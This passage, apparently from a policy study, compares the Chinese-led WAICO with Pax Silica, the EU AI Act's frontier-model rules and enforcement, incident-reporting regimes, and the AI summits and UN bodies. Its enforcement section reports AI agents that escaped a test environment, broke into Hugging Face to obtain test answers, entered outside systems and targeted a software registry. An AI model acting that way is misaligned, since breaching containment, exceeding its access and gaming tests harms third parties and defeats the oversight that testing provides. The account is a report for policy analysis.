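Unlike the Pax Silica Declaration, the WAICO agreement is a treaty, so signing it is only the first step. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, in a decision reproduced in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported that China was the first country to ratify. Later that month, Russia's prime minister signed a resolution accepting the agreement, and Vesti reported that Russia's foreign ministry would notify China, which keeps the official record of who has joined.

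It is unclear whether the treaty is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian resolution, so the two may have been confused. On 9 November, China's foreign ministry was still speaking of getting the organisation up and running, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). A treaty with 38 signatories also would not normally take effect after only one or two ratifications.

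### What WAICO is supposed to do

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote international cooperation and governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by a communications body of former Soviet states, lists three main functions: aligning technical standards, making different AI systems work together, and supporting open-source AI.

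Klerk.ru reports that WAICO will also help its members exchange experience and technology, coordinate their national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and introduce AI in industry and medicine. It is meant to treat the United Nations as the main forum for AI governance, so its founders do not present it as a replacement for the UN.

The day after the signing, China's economic planning agency and foreign ministry convened government representatives of the signatories in Shanghai to discuss governance, industrial cooperation and how to set up and run the organisation. China presented its own experience and offered to share more of what it had developed, according to Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026). This was a planning meeting chaired by China, not a session of a governing body that could adopt rules.

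Xinhua and the RCC describe WAICO's aims but not its organs, its voting rules, how members share its costs or how many ratifications it needs. These details will determine how much control China has. If WAICO decides by consensus, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does, any member will be able to block a decision, including one that China wants. If votes depend on financial contributions, China could have far more power than the other members, as it does at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. China led the bank's founding a decade earlier and has about a quarter of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions on its own.

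Many of the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding members are poor, so China will probably pay for most of the training and technical help. An organisation that depends on one donor has reason to avoid projects the donor dislikes, even if every member has an equal vote. Kindleberger would have regarded these payments as leadership, because China would be paying more than its share of the cost. But China would also gain customers for its technology and support for its diplomacy, which is closer to the self-interested leadership that Krasner and Gilpin described.

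### The two governments' reasons

The State Department says Pax Silica is meant to reduce "coercive dependencies" and protect the materials and capabilities that AI requires. China's 2025 rare earth controls gave other countries good reason for this concern. A country that could lose its supply of a mineral because of a dispute between two other governments has reason to look for a second source, whatever it thinks of the United States. But new mines and refineries are expensive, and companies hesitate to invest if cheap Chinese supplies could return and undercut them. Governments can help by coordinating to make demand for the new supplies more certain.

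The State Department has also called Pax Silica a "positive-sum partnership" that is "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY. This is more plausible for minerals than for the rest of the programme, because more mines make supplies more secure for everyone, while full packages of American technology compete directly with Chinese products. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the whole initiative as an attempt to build a coalition that can compete with China on AI supply chains.

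China bases its case for WAICO on the exclusion of developing countries. Xi called the organization an answer to the Global South, as these countries are often known, and announced 5,000 places for their people on AI training courses and seminars. He also said that no country should put its own security above that of others or stretch the idea of national security too far, a clear reference to American export controls, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

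Many governments share this complaint. Most countries have no frontier developer, no advanced chip factory and little influence over the companies whose systems their citizens use. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Pax Silica invites countries mainly for what they can contribute to a supply chain or buy from it, so Lesotho and Togo have much less reason to join.

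But China also restricts technology and minerals for its own security, and it benefits commercially from WAICO. Countries that learn to use Chinese models are more likely to buy Chinese cloud services and, once there are enough to export, Chinese chips. Russia openly acknowledged a similar motive. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that taking part would help promote Russian products in foreign markets, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*.

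Differences in technology help explain why Pax Silica is selective and WAICO is open. The United States can withhold chips from countries outside its club. China's strongest offer is its open-weight models, which anyone can download whether or not their government has joined WAICO. China therefore gains little by restricting membership, and each new member strengthens its claim to speak for most of the world. This fits the prediction that leading powers form clubs around benefits they can withhold and open institutions around those they cannot. The support for that prediction is weak, however, because a country that is behind in chips and wants diplomatic support would probably seek many members anyway.

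In November 2026, shortly before a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote that China hoped the United States would join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. China had nothing to lose by asking. If the United States accepted, it would enter an organisation whose founding agreement it had no part in writing. If it refused, China could point to the refusal as proof that China was the more cooperative of the two.

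### Kazakhstan and the draft letter

Kazakhstan took part in Pax Silica's June summit in Washington as a member and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, attended the Shanghai conference and praised China's leadership. This was normal diplomacy for Kazakhstan, which lies between Russia and China, produces more uranium than any other country, and has long tried to keep good relations with both neighbours and with the West.

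Reuters reported on 14 August that Kazakhstan's double membership had alarmed officials in Washington, who had drafted a letter to the 35 governments that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," they wrote, in extracts published by The Jerusalem Post. They urged countries to "choose deliberately" and described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that a country could not combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

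The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* notes that the letter never names China. Al Manassa, an Egyptian news site, explains that joining the Chinese initiative could affect a country's current or future place in Pax Silica. The mention of future membership makes sense because some recipients had signed only the Statement.

Reuters saw an undated draft of the letter and could not find out when the State Department planned to send it or whether officials might change it first. The department refused to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". China's embassy in Washington said that China opposed politicizing trade and technology, according to Michael West Media's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race with China*. By early December 2026 there seemed to be no public confirmation that the department had sent the letter, and no published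 reply from Kazakhstan or any other recipient. The draft is therefore evidence of what some American officials wanted, but not yet of a rule.

There is a reasonable case for such a rule. Pax Silica's members may need to discuss which suppliers are vulnerable, how smugglers obtain chips and which Chinese investments worry them. They would speak less freely if one member were also helping China coordinate national AI strategies. Such a member might also use American chips and training to support projects that benefit Chinese companies. For much the same reason, military alliances often refuse to share secrets with a partner that buys sensitive equipment from their adversary.

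But the Declaration these governments signed does not require exclusivity. If the United States now treats their signatures as a promise of it, it will have changed the terms after they joined, as it did for data centre owners in Southeast Asia. Joining Pax Silica requires so little that few governments would lose much by leaving. The greater damage would be to later offers, since a government deciding whether to accept American safety rules in return for chips would have to consider what other conditions might follow.

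The threat of expulsion is also weaker than it sounds. The Declaration does not guarantee Kazakhstan a supply of chips, so the United States could not take one away by expelling it. The United States could refuse to license chips to Kazakhstan whether or not Kazakhstan was a member. Expelling a mineral-rich country would also make it harder for Pax Silica to find suppliers outside China, which is one of its main aims.

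In 2015 the United States had also urged its allies to stay out of a Chinese-led institution, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Britain joined anyway, and Germany, France, Italy, Australia and South Korea followed. The United States had little to offer them in place of the bank and was unwilling to punish close allies for joining it. Its position in AI is stronger because it controls chips that most countries want and cannot get elsewhere. To make the letter effective, it would have to link chip licences openly to a country's choice between the two groups. Southeast Asian governments responded quickly in November when their chips were at risk.

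### Rival blocs or different jobs

Some evidence suggests that these are rival blocs. Each of the two leading AI powers sponsors one group and has stayed out of the other. The groups have more than 60 members between them, counting the EU as one, but Reuters knew of only one country, Kazakhstan, that had joined both. The Elcano Royal Institute sees Pax Silica as an attempt to draw a political and material perimeter. If the State Department enforced the draft letter, no country could belong to both groups, which is one sign of rival regimes.

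The small overlap in membership is not by itself good evidence of exclusion, because the two organisations may appeal to different countries. Most of WAICO's members make no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, so they were never obvious candidates for Pax Silica. Japan and Britain do not need China to train their officials in using AI.

On the other view, the two groups do different jobs. Pax Silica organises supply chains, and WAICO helps countries that are behind in AI catch up. A government could then buy American chips, use Chinese models and follow its own rules. Malaysia and Indonesia already come close to this. Both signed the WAICO agreement in July and began adapting to the American chip rule in November. Neither has treated its WAICO membership as a reason to resist American controls, and the United States has not publicly cited that membership as a reason to apply them.

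The distinction between supply chains and capacity-building is not as clean as it first appears, however. The State Department has its own AI assistance project for Pax Silica members. WAICO plans to work on technical standards and industrial cooperation, which affect what companies can sell. The amount of competition depends on the subject:

| | What the United States offers | What China offers | Can a country use both? |
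|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The most advanced chips, under licence | Huawei systems, in short supply | Yes, if American licences allow it |
| Models | American models as part of a package | Open-weight models and training | Yes, since open models can run on American chips |
| Rules | A preference for light regulation | Common technical standards, not yet written | Yes, until either side makes conflicting demands |

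The two groups compete least over chips for now, because China has few to export. They already compete strongly over models. China's open-weight models are cheap, and a government can adapt them to a local language and run them on its own computers, so they appeal even to countries that depend on American hardware. The American package is meant to stop customers from running Chinese models on American hardware. If it succeeds, a country's choice of chips will gradually determine its choice of models, and countries will find it harder to work with both groups, as Malaysia does.

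Technical standards could divide countries more permanently. Suppose WAICO adopted one method for certifying that an AI system is safe to use in hospitals, and the United States promoted another. A country that required WAICO's certificate would shut out American companies that lacked it, even if its government did not want to take sides. The problem would largely disappear if each group accepted the other's certificates, or if both adopted a standard from an existing international body. WAICO has not adopted any standards yet.

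At the end of 2026, the second view therefore describes states' behaviour better than the first, though the United States has considered a policy that would make the first true. Neither group has binding rules on AI that conflict with the other's, and several countries work with both powers. This would change if the United States made chip licences depend on leaving WAICO, or if WAICO members had to adopt standards that American products did not meet. China could also force a choice by offering its best models only to WAICO members, but it would lose much of the goodwill it gains by giving them away.

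### Frontier safety in both groups

Pax Silica has no safety rules for frontier models. Its signatories have not agreed to test models before release, report accidents to one another or limit what developers may publish. The Declaration mentions frontier models only as an area for partnership. When the signatories speak of trusted partners, developers and networks, they mainly mean suppliers that a hostile government does not control. A model from a trusted supplier can still behave in ways its developer did not intend or help someone make a biological weapon.

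The closest Pax Silica's members come to a safety measure is their interest in protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". They could build on this by agreeing on minimum security for model weights, which would make it harder for criminals and governments to steal a dangerous model. Many members have the technical skill to help, and the United States would benefit directly. But the AI Opportunity Statement is at odds with any measure that companies could describe as strict regulation, and the Trump administration has already removed the export control on model weights that the Diffusion Rule introduced.

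WAICO at least has safety among its aims. Its members want to promote "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI, and Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI must remain under human control. Its work on technical standards could eventually include tests for dangerous capabilities, but none of the announcements describes a duty to run them or a body that would check the results. China is the only member with leading frontier developers, and it can already regulate them under its own law. A WAICO safety standard would therefore add little unless it let other members check whether Chinese companies were following it.

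WAICO's support for open-source AI makes the problem harder. Publishing a model's weights helps poorer countries because they can use and adapt it without paying a foreign company or worrying that an export control will cut them off. But nobody can recall a published model if it turns out to be dangerous. WAICO's members would have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish, and China would have to accept that these might sometimes include its own companies' best models.

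## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to test frontier models, which neither Pax Silica nor WAICO does. The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese developers. But the EU has few frontier developers and depends on American designs for most of its AI chips. Its influence comes mainly from its market of about 450 million people, which may not be enough to set rules for an industry based elsewhere.

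### What the AI Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. 10,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would reach that threshold in about a month, and 100,000 would reach it in about three days.

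A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can then argue that the model is not dangerous enough for the stricter rules. The Commission can also apply those rules to a model below the threshold, and may need to do so more often as algorithms improve.

The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission lists the main risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.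 Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from these duties.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have two more years to comply, according to *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how thorough a test must be or how much risk is acceptable. Independent experts filled in some of the details in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that sign the safety chapter must write a framework explaining which risks they would accept and what precautions they would take as their models become more capable. They then report on each systemic-risk model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules. The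 European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says that developers must also decide who in the company oversees risks, who manages them, who monitors them and who provides assurance that the system works.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and prove in some other way that it does.

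Even companies that follow the Code have a lot of discretion. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) points out that they partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. Two developers could both report an acceptable risk while applying very different standards. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. That would give regulators more information, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

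### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not punish a company for breaking the model rules. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to fix or withdraw a model, and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion.

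The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

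The requests followed serious accidents. In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to the test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems.

It is unclear whether the Act applies to such accidents, because it generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that many experts therefore think the Act does not apply, while a Commission official argued that it can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament consider this a gap in the law. By mid-October the Commission had found no breach and fined nobody.

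*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express) reports that the AI Office has about 125 staff. Sixty independent experts advise it, but they cannot replace full-time engineers who know how to test a frontier model. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026) reports that only eight member states had named their national contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. This delay matters less for frontier models, because the AI Office supervises them directly.

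Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The package also bans systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule. Separately, the EU abandoned proposed liability rules that would have made it easier to hold AI companies responsible for harm.

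### Does the Brussels effect apply to frontier models?

Companies sometimes follow EU rules worldwide because making a separate product for Europe would cost more. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect and gave five conditions for it in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). The market must be large, its regulators must be able to enforce their rules, and those rules must be stricter than the rules elsewhere. They must also apply to something that cannot move away to escape them, such as consumers. Finally, companies must find it impractical or too expensive to treat Europe separately. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says the EU hoped the AI Act would spread abroad as its data protection law had.

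The EU market is large enough to attract the leading American developers, but they need it less than international banks needed New York and London in the 1980s, because a developer short of computing power can sell what it has elsewhere. European regulators have strong legal powers but few staff. Their rules are stricter than American federal law, since Congress has only proposals for regulating frontier AI. In practice, the discretion left to developers makes the European rules less strict. European customers cannot move to escape the rules, but development and internal testing can take place anywhere, and the July accidents happened during internal tests.

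The last condition depends on the duty:

| What a company has to do | Can it do this only for Europe? |
|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | No, if it sells the same model everywhere |
| Protect the weights from theft | Not effectively, because a thief needs only one poorly protected copy |
| Train the model to behave differently | Yes, but it would have to maintain a second version |
| Block certain answers | Yes, by checking where the user is |
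| Report incidents to a regulator | Yes |
| Offer the model at all | Yes |

Testing and security measures are therefore the most likely to benefit people outside Europe. But many leading developers had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so similar practices worldwide would not prove that the EU caused them. Stronger evidence would be a company changing a model everywhere because the AI Office ordered it to, but no such case is publicly known.

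Companies can also withhold products from the EU. Google launched its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July. In 2024 Meta refused to license some of its image-reading Llama models to users based in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. Both companies were mainly concerned about other European rules, especially on data protection, but they showed that it is practical to treat Europe as a separate market.

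The American government severely restricted the distribution of Anthropic's Mythos model outside the United States. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months to get permission to test it. Withholding a model from Europe still leaves Europeans at risk, since someone elsewhere could use it to attack a European hospital over the internet. The Brussels effect depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe, so it is weakest for models that their developers or governments consider too dangerous to sell widely.

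European rules can also spread when other governments copy them. The German research institute GIGA (2025) describes South Africa's AI policy framework as similar to the EU's. But it found that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates preferred light regulation, and that Japan had moved from stronger rules towards a mixture of European and American approaches.

### One accident under three sets of rules

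California and China also have rules that cover advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The largest of these developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China. They mainly regulate content, but they also require providers whose services could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

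All three require companies to report some incidents:

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report? | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Injury, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way | Illegal content or illegal use of the service |
| How quickly? | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Promptly |
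| Who receives it? | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | State emergency services office | The relevant Chinese authority |

Suppose a company offers the same chatbot in the EU, California and China. Hackers alter the model's weights to remove its safeguards, and it begins giving users instructions for making explosives. One user follows them and kills somebody. The company would have to report the death in the EU, the unauthorised change that led to it in California, and the illegal content in China. It could use one investigation for all three reports if it met the earliest deadline.

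The EU, California and China would not all have required a report of the attack on Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable in the EU, and OpenAI did report it there. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) doubts that California required a report. Three of the state's four categories require actual harm such as injury, death or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition. China's generative AI measures exclude research that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not have covered an internal test, although other Chinese cybersecurity rules might have.

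China's rules are broader in other ways. A provider whose chatbot produced banned political content would have to report it in China, but normally not in California or the EU.

Even in the EU, companies have to judge which incidents are serious enough to report. OpenAI did not file a report when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, or when they used a German-language website as a makeshift forum. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly. OpenAI says the agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks, and it could not confirm researchers' claims that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

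These differences mostly create extra work rather than conflicting obligations, because a company can file different reports with different governments. A conflict could arise, however, if the AI Office asked a Chinese developer for detailed records. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, and Chinese regulators might treat the AI Office as such a body. Arnold and Llerena explain that the AI Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement, which offers a partial remedy. The EU could reach such an agreement more easily with Britain or the United States than with China, because China has less reason to trust the EU with its companies' secrets.

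### A binding treaty with large exceptions

The Council of Europe's framework convention would create duties between states, which the AI Act does not. Its parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply its principles to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take other suitable measures. Governments do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

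The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign the convention in September 2024, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. But signing does not bind a state to the convention, which takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. It had not taken effect by the end of 2025.

Ratifying the convention would not make it a comprehensive treaty. China is not a signatory, and the convention does not limit compute or require specific tests of frontier models. Its parties set up their own oversight bodies and report to a conference that cannot inspect a laboratory or fine a government. A country could comply while its companies trained models with dangerous capabilities and kept them for internal use. In the EU, the Commission intends to implement the convention mainly through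 the AI Act, so the convention would add few duties for developers there.

### American pressure and a third model

In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A large penalty on an American AI developer under the AI Act would probably provoke a similar response. Before enforcement of the Act began, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

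There is little evidence so far that American pressure has weakened the model rules. The Omnibus left their main duties in place, and European worries about competitiveness help explain why it delayed other rules. In a 2024 report for the Commission, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had called for a less burdensome AI Act. The effect of American pressure will be easier to judge when the AI Office has to decide whether to fine an American company.

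CERRE recommends that the EU build an alternative to the American and Chinese approaches with middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore. Like the EU, these countries want safe AI and are trying to influence powerful companies based elsewhere. The partners would coordinate their rules and keep trade open among themselves. They would also support open models and use competition law to prevent a few developers from dominating. Amazon and Microsoft, which have large interests in AI, supported the project behind the proposal, although CERRE says its research is independent.

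A larger group of governments would be harder for developers to abandon. If the EU alone demanded a test, a company might delay its launch there, but it would lose far more by also delaying in Britain, Canada and Japan if they made the same demand. Persuading them to do so would be difficult. Middle powers have generally preferred voluntary standards, and Britain, Japan and Singapore are also founding signatories of Pax Silica. They might hesitate to join a group that the United States saw as an attempt to regulate its companies. Governments could start modestly by accepting one another's safety tests and incident reports, which would reduce the burden on companies without requiring every government to copy the AI Act.

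The EU is already a great power by Drezner's measure, which is market size. It can lead by setting conditions for companies that want to sell there, and other countries benefit without contributing when a company sells the same, safer model everywhere. This resembles the leadership Kindleberger described, though on a small scale. But the EU cannot make the United States or China accept a treaty, and it has little control over models that stay inside foreign laboratories.

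Europe controls one bottleneck in chip production, ASML's lithography machines. But withholding them to put pressure on American developers would interrupt supplies to the factories that make those developers' chips, which would also hurt European buyers of the same chips. Denying market access is a more practical threat, though it would hurt European companies that want the best models. The EU will have the most influence if developers believe it would keep a dangerous model off the market even when European companies were asking for it.

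## The AI summits and the United Nations

European law applies only to companies that sell in Europe, and American chip controls set no safety conditions. The United States, China and most other countries have discussed frontier AI safety together mainly at summits that began in Britain in 2023 and, since 2026, in two new United Nations bodies. Neither the summits nor the UN bodies can give orders to governments or companies. They produce declarations, test methods and scientific reports, which have an effect only if someone with power uses them.

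### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

| Summit | Who signed the main text | Leading AI states that stayed out | What it contained on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | Recognition that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers from 27 countries and the EU | China | A plan to define thresholds for severe risks |
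| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | The United States and Britain | Nothing specific |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | None | General support for secure and trustworthy AI |

At Bletchley Park, the United States and China both signed a declaration describing the dangers of AI. Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test models, and the signatories supported a scientific report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

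The Seoul summit produced the most specific promises. Ministers gave examples of severe risks, including models that help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, although China's government had not signed the ministers' statement. Each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could punish a company for breaking its promise.

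France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and focused on investment. President Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and the European Commission's president announced a €200 billion fund. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that companies and researchers presented their work on safety in hotels around the city, while the organisers gave Bengio's report a back room. In *Paris AI Summit summary*, the computer scientist Knott points out that the final statement did not mention the report.

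The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris AI summit agreement for different reasons. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, the British government thought the text lacked practical clarity and avoided questions of national security, while Vice President JD Vance warned against too much regulation.

India's AI Impact Summit continued the move towards AI adoption, with an emphasis on what poorer countries could gain. Companies promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. The United States signed the summit declaration this time, though its delegation told the summit that it rejected global governance of AI. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027.

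The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, while the commitments on safety became vaguer. Part of this growth was healthy, because countries without frontier developers wanted to discuss problems that affected them, but it is also easy to sign a text that requires nothing. By Drezner's test of whether governments changed their behaviour afterwards, the New Delhi declaration looks more like a sham standard than a common rule.

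*The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) describes the same change at that year's meeting of seven rich democracies. It suggests that rapid progress in AI led governments to compete for its benefits instead of cooperating on safety. This can only be part of the explanation, because AI progressed even faster in 2026, yet several governments returned to safety. By then, accidents and cyberattacks had made the risks easier to see.

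### The network of testing institutes

The summits also led governments to build a network of institutes that test AI models. Gabriela Ramos, a former official of the OECD and UNESCO, wrote in the Argentine newspaper Perfil that the institutes were among the summits' most promising results. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 and became its first chair. The other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

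In a joint test, several institutes run the same tasks on the same model and compare their scores. If the scores differ, the institutes can look for the cause in their methods. They ran three rounds in the network's first year:

| Round | What the institutes tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | An open-weight model from Meta, on general knowledge, false statements and several languages | Small differences in method could change the scores |
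| Early 2025 | Two open-weight models, with more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages | Safeguards varied between languages, and automated graders were not always reliable |
| Mid-2025 | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Methods for testing chatbots do not transfer easily to agents |

A treaty that banned models above some level of risk would need a measure of risk that every party accepted, as bank regulators accepted a common capital ratio. The joint tests show how far governments are from having one, since even friendly institutes had to work out why their scores differed. The tests also have limited practical effect, because companies can release a model without a good result from the network.

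In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes a narrower purpose of improving the science of testing. Governments that disagree about regulation can more easily stay in a group with this purpose, but each decides separately what to do with the results.

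The American institute has changed more than the network has. It took no part in the Paris summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a more commercial focus, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the US Department of Commerce. The institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

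CAISSI still tests models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. But its mission, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, also includes protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. It examines rival countries' models for security flaws and hidden foreign influence, and has assessed a recent model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. A Chinese developer could reasonably suspect that such a test was partly motivated by US-China competition, even if the results were accurate. CAISSI receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

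China does not belong to the network. In February 2025 several Chinese research organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in discussions with foreign institutes but does not take part in the joint tests. This absence matters because the countries with the most advanced models most need to trust each other's measurements. China has been more willing to join forums open to every country, signing three of the four summit texts and supporting the UN's new bodies.

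### The UN scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies in a single resolution, without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss it. The panel must publish an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not recommend particular policies. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military AI.

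The agreement broke down when the Assembly had to choose the panel's members. More than 2,600 people applied, and three UN bodies reviewed the applications before Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 people. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine did so because of a Russian member, according to AP (2026). America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. According to the UN record of the meeting, Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries, regretted that a vote had been called.

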